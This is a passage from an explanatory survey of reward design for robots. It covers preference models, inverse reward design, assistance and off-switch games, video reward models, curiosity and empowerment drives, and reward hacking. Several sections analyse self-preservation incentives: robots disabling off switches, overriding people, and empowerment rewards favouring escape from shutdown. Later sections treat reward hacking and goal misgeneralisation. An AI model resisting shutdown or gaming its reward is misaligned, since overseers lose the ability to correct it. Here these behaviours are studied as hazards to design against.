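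Suppose a robot tries three times to put a glass on a shelf. It sets the glass down gently in attempt A, bangs it down in B and drops it in C. People prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in three out of four. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, so the scores could be 0 for C, 1.1 for B and 2.2 for A. These scores imply odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, that people would prefer A to C, a pair nobody compared. Training adjusts a reward model to make the choices people made more probable, and the model can then score attempts that nobody has judged.

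The example also shows two weaknesses. The difference in score between dropping the glass and banging it down is the same as between banging it down and setting it down gently, though a broken glass matters far more. This happens because the formula treats how reliably people prefer one attempt as a measure of how much better it is. The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all three changes none of the probabilities, so the scores can rank two attempts without showing whether either succeeded. When the people comparing attempts disagree, the fitted score blends their views, which raises further problems once a robot learns from many users.

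### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer expects a robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. This works well in training, but the robot then encounters lava, which she had not thought of, and may drive through it if it optimizes the reward as written.

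Their method assumes that the engineer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and makes no assumption about other environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β expresses how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Using β, the robot can work backwards from the reward she wrote to the probability of each possible true reward. Suppose the true reward for a step on lava could be −100, 0 or +100, all equally likely at the start. The training environment had no lava, so the engineer's reward would have worked equally well there in all three cases, and they remain equally likely.

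The average of the three values is 0, so a robot that maximises the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst value in a sample of likely rewards. Here that value is −100, so the robot goes around the lava.

They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. The robot avoided lava far more often than one that took the reward literally, even when it received only raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. It did less well when a program first sorted each patch of ground into grass, dirt or target. The engineer's reward then depended on those labels, which made it harder for the robot to work out which rewards based on the raw readings would fit the same behaviour.

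Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would go around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes around lava. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the engineer instead. The method also fails if the true reward is not among those the robot considers. It assumes that the engineer's errors are random, but Booth and colleagues found that people make the same mistakes repeatedly.

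### Assistance games and the off switch

In the three methods above, the person acts first and the robot draws conclusions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. When the robot learns that someone wants coffee, it aims for that person to have coffee, rather than wanting coffee itself.

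In such a game, a person can get a better result by acting less efficiently in order to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes people act as if alone would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that interprets this choice as a signal of their preferences makes 50 of each, worth 50.

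Solving these games exactly takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

The best-known application concerns switching a robot off. A robot that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to prevent this, because it receives no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better to leave its off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

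Suppose a warehouse robot is about to clear away some boxes. It estimates a 60% chance that clearing them is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and the owner always decides correctly, the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the owner stops the robot only when the action would do harm. The paper proves this for any estimate that leaves both good and bad outcomes possible, provided that the owner decides rationally. The owner's decision has to carry information about the action. If a random event such as lightning stopped the robot instead, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

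The argument fails under several conditions that real robots could easily meet. One is that people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is worse if the person errs more than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. That can be the right policy, and the paper points out that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. But it also means that an overconfident robot will override competent people.

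A robot that has other ways to learn what the person wants may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Designers cannot solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose useful actions.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raises a more serious objection, that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong things. In one of his examples, a risky action gives the person a gain of 2 in half of all cases and a loss of 50 in the other half, while a safe action always gives a gain of 1. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, but it can learn from the person's orders. In 10% of robots, however, a programmer has made a sign error, so the loss of 50 appears as a gain of 54. For these robots the risky action looks better in both cases, and no order to shut down can change that. They cause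 the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the working robots can gain.

Carey finds that the average becomes positive again if the robot must obey a shutdown command whatever its estimates. Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly limits the off-switch argument, which does not help with an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference. The hand-written rewards used in ordinary robot training are settled in this sense. The game therefore gives a good reason to build robots that remain uncertain about their objectives, but they still need a switch that cuts the power.

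### Reward models that watch video

Fitting a reward to one person's demonstrations or choices must be repeated for every new task. Since about 2022, researchers have been building general reward models, which take a video of a robot and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and return a score. These models don't need to be given the positions of objects, so they also work outside a simulator.

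The main difficulty is finding failures to learn from, because most collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successes into examples of failure in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was labelled a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appears to stop halfway. A vision-language model checked the resulting labels. With real successes and failures from tests of robot policies added, the dataset had about 45,000 training examples.

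The resulting model, RoboReward, gives one grade at the end of an attempt. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. On 2,831 examples that people had checked, the larger version was wrong by 0.67 of a grade on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task, was wrong by 0.69. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller version rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

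The researchers then used the grades to train a real arm on two tasks. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the rates were 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The grade depends only on the final state, so a robot that handles the drawer roughly can still earn a 5. Whoever wrote the grading scale therefore set part of the objective for every robot trained on it.

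Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, wanted a score for every moment of an attempt. For a successful demonstration they could use the time, so that a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. That does not work for a failed attempt, in which the robot may get close and then drop the object. They therefore added comparisons, which need no exact figure. During training, Robometer sees two videos and has to pick the better one. The pair can be

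- a success and a failure at the same task;
- an attempt at the instructed task and an attempt at another one;
- a successful video and a copy that partly runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model returns the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also indicates which is better. Every training video has eight frames, so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

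Training on comparisons made Robometer's final scores much better at ordering failed, mediocre and successful attempts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation, a version trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. RoboReward scored about 0.5 on the same test, which Robometer's developers had designed. They also found that RoboReward often gave full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

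### Five questions behind one word

RoboReward's grade and Robometer's progress curve are both called rewards, but they answer different questions. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey from November 2026, sort 114 methods by the question that each one answers:

- **Is it done?** Outcome models judge whether the robot has succeeded or will fail. RoboReward belongs here, as does SAFE, which reads a policy's internal signals and raises an alarm when failure looks likely.
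- **How far along is it?** Progress models place the attempt on a scale from start to finish. ProcVLM first lists the actions that remain and then gives a percentage.
- **Which is better?** Relative models compare two attempts, or two moments of the same attempt. Robo-Dopamine compares the scene before and after a step and returns a positive or negative number.
- **What is still to come?** Value models estimate the return to expect, the time left or the progress within the current stage. RynnValue predicts the seconds to completion.
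- **Several of these at once?** Hybrid models, such as Robometer, give separate answers to two or more of the questions.

Task progress and expected return can differ. If a robot knocks a book off the shelf where it had just put it, progress falls because the task is no longer done. Expected return depends on the policy that continues the attempt, so it may hardly change if the robot nearly always picks the book up again, but it would fall a great deal with a clumsier policy. A model that predicts whether the book will end up on the shelf is therefore unsuitable for checking whether it is there now.

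### How well the scores follow the task

Liang, Lin and colleagues also built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots using learned policies to carry out 52 tasks, so the failures were real. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and whether each camera showed enough to judge it. The researchers paid special attention to three cases that are rare in ordinary recordings: a robot making wiping movements with an empty gripper, an object in the wrong place, and a finished step that comes undone. They also tested the common problem of a camera missing the decisive moment.

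They tested 27 evaluators, of which 19 were specialised reward models. Many did well at judging whole attempts. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of cases. Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, did so in 75%, and a random choice would have been right in 44%. The tenth of all attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer were all full successes, as were 93% of the top tenth from RoboReward, compared with 47% of a random selection.

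Following an attempt from second to second was much harder. The researchers compared frames one second apart and kept the 17,381 steps in which the task's state had changed. In 1,702 of these, about 10%, the robot had lost progress. The table shows, for some of the evaluators, what share of these losses they caught and what share of the losses they reported were real. The last column gives value-order correlation, a common measure of how steadily the score rises over time in successful attempts.

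| Evaluator | Losses caught | Reported losses that were real | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% | not measured |
| Flora-Rewarder | 47% | 17% | 0.92 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.70 |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Elapsed time only | 0% | none reported | 1.00 |

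The last row is a control that reports only how much time has passed, without using the video. It gets a perfect correlation but never detects a loss, so a high correlation is no evidence that a model can recognize what the robot has achieved. RoboReward can also score well on this metric while missing nearly every loss. It has only five grades, so its score often stays the same when the state changes, but it still rises over a successful attempt.

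Errors that look like progress were particularly hard to catch. General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than misplaced ones, and no specialised model caught more than half of the 54 losses caused by misplaced objects. Training on reversed videos may be part of the reason, because real failures can look different from a success played backwards. A book falling off a shelf does not look like someone shelving it in reverse, and a robot that puts a product in the wrong basket moves exactly as it should. The benchmark provides weaker evidence about finished steps that later came undone, since its 66 losses of that kind come from only seven attempts.

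No evaluator in the study could indicate that the camera did not show enough. In 22 videos the task was not visible at all, yet when general-purpose models compared two frames at a time, six of the seven still labelled 55–99% of the steps as progress, partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is more sensible. They might do better still if allowed to answer "cannot tell", but the study did not test this. Most specialised models cannot output that answer.

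More camera views helped some evaluators. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, using three views instead of one raised its combined score for catching losses and avoiding false reports from 0.35 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robo-Dopamine, which has separate inputs for several cameras, also improved, but Flora-Rewarder did not improve when it received the views tiled into one image.

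### What current reward models can be used for

The strongest evaluators are good enough to choose the best of several finished attempts or to select recordings for further training. Both uses need only a rough ranking, and a few mistakes among many recordings do limited harm. The choice of model still matters, because TOPReward, a specialised model, gave the most complete attempt the highest final score less often than would be expected by chance.

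Accepting a single attempt as finished is riskier. The researchers took 34 attempts that had failed because an action had no effect or an instruction was broken, and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3% (one attempt) for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, and 50% for VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at following changes from a single camera. So a model that is relatively good at one of these jobs can be poor at another. With only 34 attempts, even the 3% is weak evidence of how often a warehouse would ship a wrong order.

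No current model is reliable enough to be the only monitor of a working robot. Most models in the table miss about two-thirds or more of the losses, and the one that catches nearly half is wrong in five out of six reports. A robot that handles anything fragile or dangerous also needs direct checks, such as a force sensor or a scale under the shelf.

Using the score as a reward at every step is its most demanding use, because training searches for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that the model misjudges. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is ready for this. The arm that learned to open a drawer from RoboReward's grades shows that an imperfect reward can still teach a robot something useful. But the task was short, with a single grade at the end, and checking whether the robot had learned it still required counting how often it opened the drawer.

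## Rewards generated inside the robot: curiosity, control and bodily needs

A robot can work for a long time without doing anything that a written reward or a reward model would score. For example, a robot searching a large building for one missing tool may go an hour without receiving any reward, and no engineer can write a score in advance for everything it might encounter on the way.

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the robot's own learning, control or internal state. The program usually adds it to the task reward:

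r = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

An engineer still writes the formula and chooses the weight β, so a robot's "drives" are design decisions like any other reward.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. A network called a forward model predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the reward is the size of the error:

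r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises the new observation, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of that list, and η (eta) is a scaling factor. If the model predicts (3, 1) and the actual list is (3, 5), the squared distance is 16 and, with η at 1, the reward is 8. The forward model learns from each error, so the reward for a familiar situation shrinks and the agent gets more reward by moving to less familiar ones.

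If the forward model had to predict every pixel, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would keep making large errors and collecting large rewards. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the summary φ together with a network that infers the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The movement of the leaves doesn't help with that inference, so the summary tends to leave it out.

The curiosity reward was tested in two video games. In a Doom maze of nine rooms, the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and even the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. Agents with the curiosity reward needed far fewer practice steps to learn to reach the vest. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got through a significant part of the first level. Exploration is harder and riskier for a robot arm, which has more ways to move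 than Mario and can break things.

The best-known failure of prediction-error rewards is the noisy-TV problem. Static on a television screen changes unpredictably with every frame, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can stay in front of it indefinitely. The summary φ can leave out the static if the television plays by itself. But *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) also describes noise that the agent triggers, for instance by pressing a button on a remote control. Changes on the screen then help to infer the agent's action, so training may well make φ include the static.

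Robots can run into the same problem without a television, because shadows, passers-by, sensor noise and the results of violent movement are all hard to predict. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, had to correct for this in simulated robot arms, because large movements tend to change the camera image more and so cause larger prediction errors. *PlayPolicy* (2026), which trains robot hands on recordings of human play, argues that curiosity rewards do not steer a robot towards the safe contact needed to handle objects. Without that guidance, a simulated robot mostly wastes time, but a physical one can injure someone.

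A curiosity reward also changes the objective. It does not generally have the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Engineers can reduce β during training, but they must then decide when the robot has explored enough.

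### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, describe a reward that avoids the television by paying for improvement in prediction:

r = average earlier error in region R − average recent error in region R

A region is a group of similar situations, such as "pulling this drawer". Suppose a robot can either pull a drawer or watch static, and its prediction errors develop as follows:

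| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the drawer | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Error at the television | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Progress at the drawer | – | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Progress at the television | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for prediction error favours the television from the first visit, while a reward for learning progress favours the drawer until the robot can predict it well, and then something else the robot can still learn.

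The regions are essential because a robot that simply compared its latest errors with those of a minute ago, whatever it was doing at the time, could earn rewards without learning anything. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that first tries to predict the motion of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error would drop sharply, earning it a large reward, and it could collect that reward repeatedly by looking back and forth between the two.

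In 2007, they and a colleague tried the method on a physical robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or hit. The dog could not walk, but it could turn its head, hit with a leg and crouch to bite. It had three yes-or-no sensors, which detected whether it saw a toy, held something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. The program divided the dog's experience into regions as it went along. It usually chose the action with the most expected progress at the next step, and sometimes a random one.

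In the run they describe in detail, the dog at first acted at random. It then spent a while only turning its head, and later went through periods of biting in all directions and of hitting without looking at the right toy. After that it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on hitting the one that would swing. Nobody had rewarded it for either. Each run on the dog took hours, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran the experiment 200 times in it. Every simulated run included a period of repeated, successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated, successful hitting. Only 34% followed the whole sequence from looking around to skilled use of both toys.

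The play mat contained no television. The researchers tested unpredictable events separately, with a simulated wheeled robot and a toy that responded to sounds. The robot consistently avoided the sounds that made the toy move unpredictably. *Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, a student project, provides some evidence from hardware. A real AIBO sat in front of a monitor showing three moving circles. It concentrated on the circles with predictable paths and ignored unlearnable motion, although the system still had trouble with real sensor data.

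Rewarding learning progress is harder with cameras than with three yes-or-no sensors. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues now estimate it with a second network, which learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before the model's latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error. In a simulated maze with camera images, their agent explored more places than agents using other methods, and it scored higher in Atari games. They did not test it on robots, and they say that making exploration reliably resistant to noise is an open problem.

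Zarifis and colleagues correct the raw prediction error in a related way. Their reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual error to the error expected in that situation, or 0 if the result is negative. An error of 9 earns nothing when the expected error is 9, while an error of 2 earns 0.69 when the expected error is 1. They used this reward to collect camera images for training a vision network, then tested how accurately the network reconstructed 3,000 new images. The baseline rewarded the arm only for finding views that the network reconstructed badly. Adding the raw prediction error to the baseline reward reduced the reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected version instead reduced it by 14.5%. The experiments were all in simulation, and more accurate reconstructions do not show that an arm has learned to do anything useful.

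A reward for learning progress also does not depend on whether the knowledge is useful, so a robot can earn as much by learning how a bead curtain swings as by learning how a door opens.

### Control as a reward

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a reward that would suit any machine without a new design for each task. They took their idea partly from board games. In Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available, and in a similar way money gives a person more options. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

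empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the sensor reading afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Empowerment in a deterministic environment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings that the agent can bring about. Take a robot on a grid that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the open it can reach five different squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. If it is boxed in on all sides, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

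Static on a television gives a robot no empowerment, because the picture carries no information about the robot's actions. But a working television with 100 channels would give it log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, if it could select any channel within the time allowed. A robot that maximised empowerment might therefore stay near the remote control. Klyubin and colleagues give a similar example from simulated evolution. If an agent lives in the dark but can produce a flash that it sees, selection for empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they are useful.

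Computing empowerment exactly also takes a lot of computation. With five possible actions, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps, and a real robot has far more than five actions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports that this led earlier researchers to use approximations that do not produce a single policy that keeps the robot's options open. The paper offers a method for bodies with many joints by linking empowerment to skill discovery, and it notes that the result is sensitive to how the program represents the world. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) explains that skill discovery usually maximises the mutual information between a skill and the movement it produces. A four-legged robot trained this way learns a set of movements that are easy to tell apart, but somebody still has to find out which ones are useful.

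### Charge, heat and other bodily needs

A robot also has needs that an engineer can measure directly, such as charge and temperature. Oudeyer and Kaplan do not count rewards based on these needs as intrinsic motivation, because they depend on what a sensor measures, while surprise can be computed from any stream of numbers. Other researchers use "intrinsic" for any reward generated inside the robot.

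Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the standard formula as a theory of animal behaviour. Each internal variable h has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(now) − D(next)

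The numbers n and m determine how quickly the drive grows with distance from the set point. Suppose a robot's only need is battery charge, with a set point of 8 on a scale of 10, and that n is 2 and m is 1. Charging from 2 to 4 reduces the drive from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. Charging from 6 to 8 adds the same amount of energy but gives a reward of only 4, and charging beyond 8 gives a negative reward.

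Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward over time is the same as keeping the body close to its set points, provided that later rewards count for less. A little algebra shows why:

D(now) − D(next) = [D(now) − γD(next)] − (1 − γ)D(next)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, so over an endless run it adds up to the starting drive whatever the robot does. The remaining term is a penalty at every step proportional to the drive, equal to 1% of it when the discount factor is 0.99. If the discount factor is 1, the penalty vanishes, and a robot that runs its battery almost flat before recharging gets the same total reward as one that stays charged.

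A robot with this reward can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, and when the signal came without ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. A delivery robot might likewise learn to charge before a long trip.

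The reward depends on estimates of what the body needs, and those estimates can be wrong. In the animal theory, the brain judges food partly by taste, so very tasty food can cause overeating. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make the same kind of mistake. Agents can also find it harder to look after themselves as their condition gets worse. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which studies agents that can sense a partner's needs as well as their own, calls this vulnerability. Agents also need a way to choose between competing needs. The formula combines the needs into one number, while *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, also describes systems in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to select the next action.

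Motor heat is an example of a bodily need that can be hard to reward on real hardware. Walking robots often stop because a few leg motors overheat long before the battery is empty. A motor warms up over minutes, but typical discounting gives little weight to rewards more than a few seconds away. A reward for a fall in temperature would therefore come far too late to teach the robot which steps had caused the heat.

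In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) instead penalise the temperature that the hottest motors would eventually reach if their current workload continued. This predicted temperature changes with force and joint speed within a single stride. The policy receives no temperature sensor readings, but it learns to produce less heat and spread it across the motors.

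They compared it with another learned policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Under the other policy, the robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 kilometres when carrying 5 kilograms at 1 metre per second. Under the new policy, it walked with the same load and speed for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres, until the battery ran down, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps and no load, the new policy increased the distance from 6.2 to 11.2 kilometres. These gains are large and were measured on a physical robot, but only on one model. The reward is much narrower than a general drive to stay healthy, because engineers had identified the one need that mattered and worked out the physics.

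### When the designer should reward something else

Heat is an example of a reward for something that the owner does not value in itself. The owner wants distance, and the robot covers more of it when training also penalises heat. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a general definition. They separate the designer's objective F, which scores a robot's whole history, from the reward r that the robot learns from. The optimal reward is

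r* = the reward r for which the expected value of F is highest

over the environments in which the robot may have to work. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

Suppose a robot stands at the entrance to an aisle with a parcel ten steps away at the far end. The designer assigns a reward of 1 to reaching the parcel and 0 to everything else. The robot plans only two steps ahead, so at first every plan is worth 0, and it moves forwards or backwards at random. On average it takes 72 steps to get within two steps of the parcel, and then two more to reach it. If the robot also receives an intrinsic reward of 0.1 for each square it has not visited recently, going forward is always worth more than going back, and it reaches the parcel in ten steps instead of 74.

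The same bonus harms a robot that can plan 20 steps ahead, so the best reward depends on the robot's limitations. This robot would otherwise go straight to the parcel, but the bonus makes it inspect the empty side bays first. A two-step detour into a bay earns an extra 0.1, while delaying everything else by two steps reduces the discounted reward by less than 0.04 at a discount of 0.99.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested an agent in a simulated grid with three dead-end corridors. The agent had to find a worm at the end of one corridor, and after it ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. Rewarding the agent for actions it had not taken recently helped when it could plan only a few steps ahead. The benefit disappeared once it could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find the worm from anywhere.

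In another version, the agent could plan much further ahead but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate six per 1,000. With the best combined reward, which weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, it ate 75 per 1,000 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 115. A well-chosen reward therefore made up for much of what the agent lacked, but a better memory would have helped more.

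Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards for the optimal one in the Hungry Thirsty world, which Booth and colleagues later used. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04, and agents with a much larger penalty drank too much and ate too little. Booth and colleagues' participants had less need of such a penalty because their algorithms could learn from the plain task score.

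Finding the optimal reward takes a long time because an agent has to be trained with each candidate. Testing each of the 3,240 rewards for one 75,000-step lifetime takes 243 million steps, or eight weeks of continuous work for a robot that takes 50 actions a second. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that such an exhaustive search does not scale. Sorg and colleagues later developed a method that improves the reward gradually while the agent learns.

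### Useful engineering or a hazard?

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) argues for bodily drives on engineering grounds, because a robot that balances its energy use can prioritize whatever keeps it running. Klyubin and colleagues defend rewarding control on similar grounds, since agents with more options tend to survive better and the same formula for control fits any body. Owners whose robots work far from help have good reason to want both kinds of reward.

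The objection is that an empowerment reward can favour avoiding shutdown when people want the robot to stop. A robot that is switched off cannot affect what it senses, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If someone walks towards the switch and the robot can drive off to an open floor, where its empowerment is 2.3 bits, the reward favours driving off. Locked doors and supervisors who can overrule the robot also reduce its empowerment.

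A task reward can also make a robot resist being switched off, as in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the often-repeated hypothetical of a drone that attacks its operator, the drone earns points for destroying targets. But a delivery robot with no parcels left loses no reward when its owner switches it off, whereas a robot that maximises empowerment loses reward whenever it is switched off.

Homeostatic rewards are safer in this respect because they have an upper limit. A robot that is at all its set points can only drift away from them and come back. By the algebra above, its future rewards then add up to zero or less, so it loses no reward by being switched off. It does have an incentive to resist if its battery is low and it could still reach the charger, or if a designer chooses a set point that it can never reach.

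These calculations concern ideal policies and do not measure how often a trained robot would behave this way. A robot also needs the means to act on the incentive. A walking controller that follows speed commands can change its gait to stay cool, but it does not decide where to go. A robot that plans its own route, opens doors and recognises people has many more ways to avoid the switch.

Designers can limit the risk by using the drive only in simulation and then freezing the policy, although Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their earlier preferences after the reward changed. A stop command that works whatever the policy does gives stronger protection. Narrow bodily rewards like the heat penalty are well justified for present-day robots because their benefit is measurable and the policy has little scope to exploit them. A general drive for control is much harder to justify, since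 the main evidence for it comes from simulation and, under its formula, human control over the robot lowers the reward.

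## How robots exploit the gap between the reward and the task

Written formulas, reward models and internal drives all stand in for what people want from a robot, and training strengthens any behaviour that increases the reward they give. Suppose a robot arm is meant to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one. If a reward model gives this mistake a high score, training will make it more common. This problem, called reward hacking, comes from a flaw in the reward.

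*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order, the agent followed that too, even though it received negative rewards.

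An engineer can tell the two faults apart by checking how much reward the bad behaviour earns. The arm earns a high reward for opening the wrong drawer, so a better reward would help. The agent already earns a low reward for following the anti-expert, so a better reward would not help it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a robot can have both faults at once.

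### Goals that only fit the training levels

Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally, using video games (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In one game, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

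Their formal definition has two parts. The policy earns a low reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is not:

p(behaviour | agent) > p(behaviour | device)

The left side averages over many goals an agent might have, and the right side averages over policies that nobody has optimised for anything. A robot that freezes or thrashes about in a new building does not meet the second condition, so its failure is one of capability. Langosco and colleagues consider competent failure potentially worse, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach far more harmful situations than an incompetent one.

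More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. It is also hard to predict which feature a policy will learn to follow. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of cases, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents relied more on shape than on colour.

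### More capable agents exploit more flaws

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was the first systematic study of how reward hacking depends on capability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game, and paired each with a "true" reward. They trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In five of the nine pairs, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

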